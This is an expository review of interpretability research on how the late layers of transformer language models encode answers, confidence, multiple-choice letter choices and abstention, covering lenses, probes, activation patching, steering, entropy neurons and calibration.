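# How the late layers of language models represent correct answers, option choices and declining to answer

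## How does a transformer turn its hidden states into an answer?

A large language model produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, stacks of usually a few dozen layers that take in text and output a probability for each possible next piece. The architecture has no separate step for looking up the answer to a factual question or checking whether the model has learned it, so any information that affects the answer must be in the numbers passing through the layers.

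Researchers have looked for the answer in a model's hidden states, mostly in the late layers (roughly the last quarter of the stack), which are closest to the output. They want to know whether these layers contain information about whether the coming answer is correct, which of the offered options the model has selected, and whether it will decline to answer. They can sometimes recover the right answer from the hidden states of a model that then gives a wrong one. This work requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

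### From the prompt to the first token

A competent model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for teaching how these models work, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" alone into four tokens. Each token then gets an embedding, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's layers modify these vectors, keeping one for each token position. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

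A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and only forwards: a position can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, so that for a whole layer

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state going into layer ℓ and F_ℓ is what the layer contributes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It is simply the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and once a layer has added something, it stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it.

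In the example, attention has to carry information about the landmark from the tokens of "Colosseum" to the last token, "of", which is at the answer position. The model makes a prediction at every position, but only the prediction at the answer position is for the first token of the answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the output step computes this prediction from the final hidden state at that position alone.

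Two operations remain after the last layer, L. A normalisation step rescales the vector, which matters for how confident the output looks. Then the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In Qwen3-1.7B, the small model at the centre of the experiments by Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, that means about 152,000 rows of 2,048 numbers each. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, write the computation as

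z = W_U · Norm(h_L)

p = softmax(z)

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per token. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised hidden state and that token's row, so "Rome" scores highly when the normalised hidden state points along the row for "Rome". Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

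Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Rome", 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Milan". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a layer raised all three logits by the same amount, say to 102, 101 and 100, the probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between the logits of the right token and the highest-scoring wrong token is the selection margin. Here it is 1, which makes "Rome" e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "Paris". A layer that raised only the "Paris" logit by 2 would change the answer to "Paris".

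Logits and probabilities can give different pictures of the same layer, and Wiegreffe and colleagues plot both. When a component makes an already improbable token even less likely, the change is clear in the logits but barely visible in the probabilities. Probabilities show whether a token scores higher than the rest of the vocabulary or only the few alternatives that were checked.

### Longer answers, and three kinds of question

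"Rome" may be a single token, but most answers are longer. The model picks a first token (often just the most probable one), appends it to the text, and runs again to pick the next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it (*How Confident Is the First Token?*, 2026). That paper treats the first token's distribution as an early proxy for the model's confidence in the whole answer. An example in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives this some support. It pairs a request for an explanation about Obama with the absurd answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". LLaMA3-8B gives the tokens up to "Harry Potter" almost no probability. From "Philosopher" onwards the probability is close to its maximum, because the rest of the title follows from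 its beginning, so an average over the whole answer would obscure the low probability of the wrong part.

The first token can also carry almost no content. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made Gemma4-31B begin its solutions to grade-school maths problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens in turn. Before instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), accuracy fell from 70% with the top-ranked token to 55% with the twentieth. After instruction tuning, the model put nearly all its probability on one first token, but its accuracy was almost the same whichever one it had to use, so its confidence was about phrasing. *The First Token Knows* (2026) deals with this by skipping spaces, punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:" and measuring confidence at the first token with content.

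How much the first token reveals depends on the kind of question, and three kinds recur in this research. An open question, like the one about the Colosseum, has the model answer in its own words. A lettered question lists options and asks for a letter. In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, the model is told that corn is yellow and asked what color corn is, with yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. The model has to find the answer and also link it to its letter, a step known as symbol binding. Every model they tested got the open version of these color questions right, but some did poorly when the same question called for a letter.

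Lettered questions are popular because researchers can score them by comparing four probabilities at one position. This is risky for instruction-tuned models because the letter with the highest first-token probability may differ from the one the model gives in its written reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows this mismatch in Llama2-7b-Chat, and *My Answer is C* (2024) concludes that first-token scoring "heavily misrepresents" the text answers of instruction-tuned models. The models in these papers are now old, but the concern about scoring still applies.

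The third kind of question is about a supplied passage, which may not contain the answer. For example, a passage on how the Romans built the Colosseum would not help a model answer a question about today's ticket price. When the answer is missing, the model should say so, which makes these questions useful for studying abstention. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information, as distinct from refusing a harmful request.

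### Reading a hidden state

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to the hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks the whole vocabulary at that layer. Lincroft and colleagues give an example using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, at the token "Tower", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

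The lens needs no training, which is its great attraction, but nothing guarantees that a middle layer writes in the format the unembedding expects. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on several model families. They identified two problems. The later layers' contributions do not average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the result, and the directions that carry a given piece of information drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

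TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ corrects for the drift, and the vector b_ℓ corrects for the missing average. Belrose and colleagues fit both so that the lens output matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This target may be wrong, and training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The lens estimates the model's final prediction from the hidden state at layer ℓ.

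A linear probe predicts a chosen property, such as "the answer that follows is correct", from a hidden state h without using the vocabulary. The researcher collects hidden states from many questions, labels each by whether the property holds, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high when it holds and low when it does not. Kazei's procedure is typical. It takes the hidden state at the answer position, before the model has generated anything, and compresses it to 16 dimensions. It then fits the classifier on four fifths of the questions and tests it on the remaining fifth, rotating so that each fifth is used once for testing, and repeats the process for every layer.

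Because a probe learns from labels, it can learn the wrong thing. It may memorise which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which give words random labels. A probe that does well on these tasks is memorising. A probe may also rely on features of the question, since hard questions tend to look different from easy ones. Kazei therefore trains classifiers on the question's text and topic alone, and counts only how far the probe outperforms the best of them as evidence about the model's internal state.

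Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. Of the 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B either declined or got wrong in Kazei's tests, 402 were wrong answers, so a detector that always predicted a wrong answer would be right 73% of the time. Most studies instead use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if a detector gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Kazei's best probe for telling abstentions from wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.944.

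### Changing a hidden state

Activation patching changes a model's hidden states during a run, whereas lenses and probes only read them. In the version that Lincroft and colleagues use for teaching, the researcher first runs the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and saves its hidden states. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that one state carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues get this result with the layer-20 state at "Tower". The lens had ranked "France" first for that state, so the lens's top token evidently did not fully describe what the state could do.

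The pair of prompts determines what a patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping in states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while swapping in states from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence shows where it processes the language. Copying a state from a run that works into one that fails tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other, partly because some models have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, which can make an important component look unnecessary.

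The last hidden state at the answer position fully determines the logits, so patching it into another run always transfers the answer, regardless of where the model selected that answer. The earliest layer at which the patch works is more informative.

Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state h instead of copying one in, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers commonly build v by averaging the hidden states in each of two contrasting groups of examples and taking the difference between the averages, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. Steering works better in some cases than in others, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) links its success to how cleanly the two groups separate.

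Even when steering works, v may not be the signal the model normally relies on. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this in two settings, turning verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. The steering vectors that worked were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's hidden states with and without the task. When scaled down to that typical length, they had very little effect. I read this as a fairly serious warning that a large enough steering vector can produce the right output through a process the model never uses without steering.

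The same doubt applies to patching, because *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside the range the model normally produces.

It is less clear how often this misleads anyone. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four models to see whether they could detect interventions that succeeded through those pathways. In the unmodified models, their test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task for one method, which searches for an effective direction after the researchers have ruled out the obvious ones. The test also misses some of the planted pathways, so the low figures may be underestimates.

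### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe can find any direction that correlates with its labels, whether or not later layers use it. Unused information is likely to remain in the residual stream, because what one layer adds stays there until another cancels it. Even at the final layer, a probe can detect a signal that doesn't affect which answer the model chooses. Suppose hidden states before correct and incorrect answers differ along some direction, and moving along it raises the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" equally. A probe could then use that direction to predict errors well, even though moving along it doesn't favor "Rome" over "Paris". The lenses have a similar limit. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) calls logit-lens readability "representational rather than causal evidence".

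Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied tiny two-layer models that had learned to close nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the hidden states, but deleting the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener, by contrast, reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the models do use the depth signal to help steer attention.

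High probe accuracy and causal influence can each occur without the other. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, swapping the hidden state of one object could change the count, although probes recovered little about the count from that state. In the last layers, probes on the objects' hidden states passed 90% accuracy, but swapping those states did not change the count. Similarly, after a language model's final layer, the hidden states at every position except the answer position cannot influence the next token, however much a probe can extract from them.

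The gap also appears outside toy models and image models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, a linear readout often recovers the broader category a word belongs to, but the same directions only weakly control which words the model predicts. In two smaller Llama models, the directions worked fairly well both for recovering the category and for controlling predictions.

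To test whether a model uses a signal that a probe has found, researchers usually remove the probe's direction and check whether the model's performance drops. A drop is evidence that the model uses the signal, provided that removing a random direction of the same size reduces performance less. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the model may store the same information elsewhere, or a backup component may have compensated for the loss.

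## What do the last layers do to the output probabilities?

The last layers can make a model more or less confident without changing its answer. Part of this happens in the normalisation step just before the unembedding, because a few neurons in the final layer can adjust how much that step shrinks the logits. The top answer's probability therefore depends on the overall scale of the logits as well as on how the candidates compare.

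### Stages of processing by depth

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The models usually kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy. The exceptions were at the ends of the stack, where removing the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model.

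From these and other tests, they propose four stages with fuzzy borders. The earliest layers join token fragments into words and names, a step that *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) places in the first 6 to 30% of layers across twelve models. The next layers build up features of the text, and the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token during this stage. From about the midpoint, the layers convert these features into a prediction. The last few layers adjust the probabilities in that prediction.

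The evidence for the last two stages comes from individual neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron. When active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Some neurons mainly raise the logits of particular tokens, and others mainly lower them. Lad and colleagues found that neurons that raise logits become common around the middle layers and peak about 85% of the way through the layers, after which neurons that lower logits outnumber them. They call the final stage "residual sharpening", but the name fits only some models. In Pythia, the logit lens sometimes shows the output distribution getting flatter in the last layers.

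Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar change at the midpoint of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, though they tested it mostly on ten grade-school maths problems. Each layer's contribution, relative to what the residual stream already holds, drops sharply around the middle and grows again in the last few layers. Skipping second-half layers at earlier positions barely affected later tokens, but those layers mattered as much as the early ones for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the current output distribution.

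### How a neuron can lower every logit at once

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. In the earlier example, logits of 2 for "Rome", 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Milan" gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is about 0.83 nats. Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. "Rome" still ranks first, but the entropy rises to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. Halving the logits lowers the confidence because it narrows the gaps between them, which an equal shift of every logit does not do.

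Some final-layer neurons have roughly this effect. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2 with very large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out what they do.

In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split this matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each one affects the logits. The strength falls almost to zero for roughly the last dozen directions. They form an effective null space, meaning that a vector in this space barely changes the logits when multiplied by the unembedding. The odd neurons, known as entropy neurons, add their output almost entirely there.

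That output still makes the hidden state longer, and the normalisation step divides by length. In its simpler modern form it is

Norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, which is proportional to its length, and g is a learned scale for each entry. GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned constant at the end.

Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and lies entirely in directions that affect the logits. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 in the null space, at right angles to the hidden state. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20. Normalisation now divides the hidden state by twice as much, which halves the part that affects the logits and therefore halves the logits.

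Stolfo and colleagues tested this route by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring the change in the model's loss (its prediction error on the text). They did this once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For entropy neurons, it removed around 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Most of the effect in those last two families therefore comes through some other route.

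In GPT-2 Small, the strongest of these neurons slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the neuron was active when the model was nearly sure, wrongly, that "otherapy" would follow "Mes". It is also active when text repeats itself. Induction heads, a type of attention head, find the earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what came next, which makes the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first pass. The entropy fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became more confident. In naturally repetitive text, it fell by up to 20%. Disabling the induction heads lowered the neuron's activation, so these heads help activate it.

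### What happens without the normalisation?

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should not work in a model with a constant divisor. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed average, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The loss rose slightly, by about 0.03 for the largest model.

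They then took the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which they also call confidence neurons, and fixed each one's activation at its average. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalisation. In a control model that was fine-tuned for just as long but kept its normalisation, the loss rose by less than in the original, so fine-tuning alone had weakened the neurons somewhat. Even so, the complete disappearance of the effect in the model without normalisation is good evidence that these neurons depend on normalisation in GPT-2.

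The models without normalisation were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for the disabled neurons alone to explain. They suggest that attention and the multilayer perceptrons now receive inputs that vary more in size, which may make them worse at handling uncertainty, but they did not test this.

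### Neurons that follow word frequency

A model with little to go on can fall back on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found final-layer neurons that move the output towards or away from this general distribution, and named them token-frequency neurons. In simplified form, such a neuron changes each logit by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency f_i:

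z_i → z_i + α ln f_i

α can be positive or negative. Unlike rescaling, this treats tokens differently, so it can change their ranking. If "Paris" were twice as common as "Rome" in the training text, α = 1 would favour "Paris" by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and cut the selection margin for "Rome" from 1 to 0.31. At α = 1.5, "Paris" would win, which is one way a common wrong answer could displace a rarer right one.

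Most of the evidence comes from Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so Stolfo and colleagues could count how often each token appears in it. The less confident this model is, the closer its output distribution comes to these token frequencies. One neuron they examined pushes it closer still by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

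Outlier dimensions, the few entries of the last hidden state that take extreme values on most inputs, also bias models toward frequent tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that disabling these dimensions made models predict frequent tokens less often and rare ones more often.

The bias may be present from the first layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models of up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. Later layers overturned some 80% of these early predictions. The lens itself might supply the predictions, because when a hidden state holds little information, favoring common words best matches the final distribution. Gupta and colleagues checked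 the lens and concluded that it reflects what the early layers contain. Calling these predictions the model's guesses is still a stretch, since nothing reads out a prediction at layer 1 unless a researcher attaches a lens.

### Newer models and later training

Entropy neurons also exist in newer models, but the findings from GPT-2 hold less well there. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) identified them in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B in *Context Copying Modulation*. In Llama-3-8B they have smaller output weights than other neurons, so the large weights that first drew attention to entropy neurons are not a reliable way to identify them.

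Their experiment also shows that the neurons can change an answer. They gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence left unfinished, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". With its entropy neurons disabled, Phi-1.5 switched from "English" to "Japanese". Switches like this were rare. Of the prompts that Phi-1.5 had completed with neither the remembered answer nor the supplied one, 2.5% switched to the supplied one, compared with 0.3% when the researchers disabled random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, disabling the entropy neurons switched 6.2% of such prompts. The models always output their top-ranked token, and in Llama-3-8B a change of scale alone cannot alter which token that is, so its switches must come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits.

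Instruction-tuned models tend to be more overconfident than their base models, and entropy neurons are an obvious possible cause. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral models and found nearly the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. They conclude that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion seems too strong, because they considered only neurons with large output weights, which may leave out the relevant ones in Llama 3 models. They also compared weights, but a neuron with unchanged output weights can still be more or less active after further training.

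Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tested several open-weight models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They describe a phase in the later layers in which confidence changes after the model's answer is settled. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which a small shift improved calibration without lowering accuracy. If they are right, models adjust their confidence over many layers, not only at the last normalisation.

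The training objective also affects the output probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary next-token training should produce calibrated answers when the model can predict its own distribution over answers from the question alone. The argument does not extend to reinforcement learning, which may therefore break calibration. Reinforcement learning also changes how confidence develops with depth. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the entropy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B drops below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while a version trained further with reinforcement learning stays above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. A confident-looking distribution at a middle layer may therefore depend more on the model's training than on the question.

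### Reading confidence from the output

The scale of the logits does not affect which answer gets the highest probability on a single question, but it does affect comparisons between questions, which researchers make whenever they use the top probability to predict errors. Top probabilities of 0.51 on one question and 0.67 on another could come from the same pattern of logits at two scales, as with "Rome" above. The selection margin has the same problem, because halving the logits halves the margin too. The ratio between two gaps, such as the gap between first and second place divided by the gap between second and third, would stay the same.

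Removing the scale could also discard useful information. If entropy neurons are more active when a confident prediction is likely to be wrong, the lower probability they produce is justified. That relationship depends on the task, and it holds poorly for questions about a supplied passage, because copying from the passage activates the neurons and is often correct.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *INTRYGUE* by disabling five induction heads. This made correct answers less probable and raised the entropy, so on balance the heads make the model more confident. But disabling the heads also made the entropy neurons less active, and disabling those neurons lowered the entropy. A correct answer copied from the passage can therefore look more uncertain than it would without the entropy neurons. To correct for this, they multiply the entropy by a score that is low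 when the induction heads are active. On one set of passage-based questions answered by Llama-2-13B, the highest entropy in the answer detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.62, and the corrected score raised this to 0.73.

The improvement is limited evidence about entropy neurons, because induction-head activity alone separated supported from unsupported answers with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 in the paper's tests. Combining it with entropy could help simply by adding a second signal, even if the neurons distorted nothing.

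The normalisation also makes it harder to trace which components produce the model's confidence. A common shortcut estimates each component's contribution to the logits while holding the divisor fixed, so it misses any effect the component has by changing the divisor. Baroni and colleagues found that the shortcut's average error for attention heads was about half the size of the true effect in GPT-2 Small, and zero in their model without normalisation.

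## How does a model choose a letter in a multiple-choice question?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must judge which option is best and link that option to its letter, a step called symbol binding. It can fail at either step, and the output alone does not show which step failed.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored Chinchilla, a family of closed models from Google DeepMind, on MMLU by letter and again by the text of the options. The 7B model got 26% by letter, about what guessing would give, but 32% by text. The 70B model got 68% by letter and 65% by text. On an artificial task that required no knowledge, only finding the letter next to a given token, only the 70B model beat chance. The 7B model apparently had a little knowledge that it could not express as a letter.

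### Attention heads that look up the letter

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It gives most of the weight to positions whose keys have a large dot product with the query, then adds the weighted sum of the values, transformed by another matrix, to the residual stream. In Chinchilla 70B, Lieberum and colleagues found what they call "correct letter" heads, which attend from the answer position to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's logit.

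The correct letter heads probably do not judge the options themselves. Each letter comes before its option's text, and attention only moves information forwards, so the hidden state at "B" contains no information about option B's text. Lieberum and colleagues found that "content gatherer" heads, the most important of them in layer 24 of 80, bring information from the text of the correct option to the answer position. The correct letter heads then use that information in their queries.

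The queries and keys encode a feature that is partly a general "Nth item in a list" and partly tied to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without weakening the heads' effect. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance.

### The layer that settles the letter

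Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the same step in open-weight models, mainly Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used MMLU, their color questions and HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

Their patching experiment uses two versions of one question, with the correct option at A in the first and at B in the second. The model answers both correctly. The researchers then patch the hidden state at the answer position from the second version into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching layer 24 switches the answer from A to B, and a single attention head in that layer is responsible. Patching earlier layers doesn't change the answer, apart from a small effect of layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag, and the layers after 24 don't undo the switch.

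With the logit lens, the choice appears at a later layer. The chosen letter's score increases most at layers 26 and 29, so the information that determines the letter is in the residual stream before the unembedding can decode it clearly. Layer 31 then raises the logits of all tokens without changing the probabilities.

Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 produces most of the difference between the chosen letter's logit and the others. Only one to four of the 32 attention heads in each of these layers contribute noticeably. The multilayer perceptron in layer 29 also raises the letters' logits, but by similar amounts for all four.

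The margin by which a model favors one letter can change while its accuracy stays about the same. When Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the three worked examples from the prompt, Olmo's accuracy stayed similar, but the model no longer assigned nearly all the probability to its chosen letter. During training, the base version of Olmo 7B went from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy on the color questions between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, and the gaps between the letters' logits kept growing afterwards.

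### Why A to D appear when the options are Q, Z, R and X

Wiegreffe and colleagues also labeled the options Q, Z, R and X. In their middle layers, Olmo and Qwen still gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt. Probability shifted abruptly to the correct letter at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Patching showed the same delay in Olmo, where a state from a Q/Z/R/X prompt transferred its letter only from layer 29, not from layer 24.

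Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 encodes the token at that position. This would explain why the model can favor a letter from A to D before it settles on the actual label. Lists in the training text usually run A, B, C, D, so a state that represents "second option" will tend to point towards "B" until a later layer retrieves the actual label. But when the labels were 1 to 4, the probability of A to D stayed negligible, although patching between lettered and numbered versions again took effect at layer 29.

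Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested more directly whether a model first picks a position and then looks up the label there. They paired prompts that differed in both the labels and the position of the right answer, then copied part of a hidden state from the second prompt into the first. Suppose the first prompt labels its options A to D and its first option is right, while the second uses Q, Z, R and X and its third option is right. The model should output "C", the third label in the first prompt, if the copied part encodes a position, and "R" if it encodes the answer token.

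Both outcomes occurred, depending on which part Mueller and colleagues copied. On easy science questions, copying at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B produced the predicted output 84% of the time for position and 99% for the token. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 88% and 94%. The method finds the relevant directions by training them to produce these outcomes, which makes success easier, but copying the entire hidden state also worked in some layers. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the result applies to successful binding and may not explain errors.

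### Judging the options before the answer position

Most of this evidence comes from the answer position, so it could miss decisions the model makes earlier in the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examines the preceding tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It uses ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and a version of the color task that begins "This object is white. What color is this object?" Leaving the object unnamed stops the model from relying on remembered facts, such as the usual color of a banana. The options are white, grey, black and brown, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (".

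The first probe reads the line break after each option and predicts whether that option is correct. Trained on ARC-Easy, it is weak in the early layers, improves through the middle layers and stays accurate through the last layer. It also works on the color questions without retraining, with an AUROC of 1.0 from layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen. At the line break after the first option, the model has not yet processed the others, so the signal there must be an assessment of that option alone.

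The color result would be weak evidence by itself, because the right color already appears in the question and the probe could be detecting the repetition. The probe was trained on science questions, which makes this less likely. But Wong and colleagues describe the probe's target sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model selects. These are usually the same on easy questions, so we can learn little from the probe about what happens when a model is wrong.

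A second probe, applied to the tokens after the last option, predicts which of the four options the model will choose. It succeeds in the middle layers at the final line break, which comes before the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy stays low until the late layers, then rises sharply.

In ordinary prompts, this probe could be reading either a position or a letter, because the first option is always A. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the texts in order, without retraining the probe. Take the white object with the options relabeled:

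(C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown

The right option is still first, but its letter is now C. A probe that reads the position will output "A", as it learned to do for first-place answers, while a probe that reads the letter will output "C". The table applies the pattern they found to this example.

| Where the probe reads | Probe's output | Is the position right? | Is the letter right? |
|---|---|---|---|
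| Line break after the last option, middle layers | A, learned as "first" | Yes | No |
| "(" after "Answer:", late layers | C | No | Yes |

When Wong and colleagues scored the probe by letter, its accuracy at the last line break collapsed in every layer, but near the answer position it approached 100% in the late layers. When they scored it by the option's place in the list, the results reversed. A probe can therefore detect the winning option's place in the list soon after the model has processed all the options, but can detect its letter only near the answer position.

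### What happens when researchers copy these signals

To test whether the model uses the signals, Wong and colleagues patched them between a clean prompt and an altered one in which the right option had a different letter or a different place. They measured the result as

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_altered) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_altered)

where ℓ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer letter. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

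They copied either the whole hidden state at the line break after each option or only its component along the first probe's direction, which serves as a correctness score. They had to choose whether to copy each clean state to the option with the same text or to the one with the same letter.

| Model and change to the prompt | Score only, same text | Score only, same letter | Whole state, same text | Whole state, same letter |
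|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters swapped | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama, texts swapped | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letters swapped | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, texts swapped | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that the correctness score is tied to the letter. A simpler reading is that the direction just represents "this option is correct", and the model uses it when it chooses. White is the right answer in both prompts, so its score should be high in both, and copying white's score from one prompt to the other should change little. Matching by letter instead copies the high score onto a wrong option, such as grey, and the model then tends to give grey's letter.

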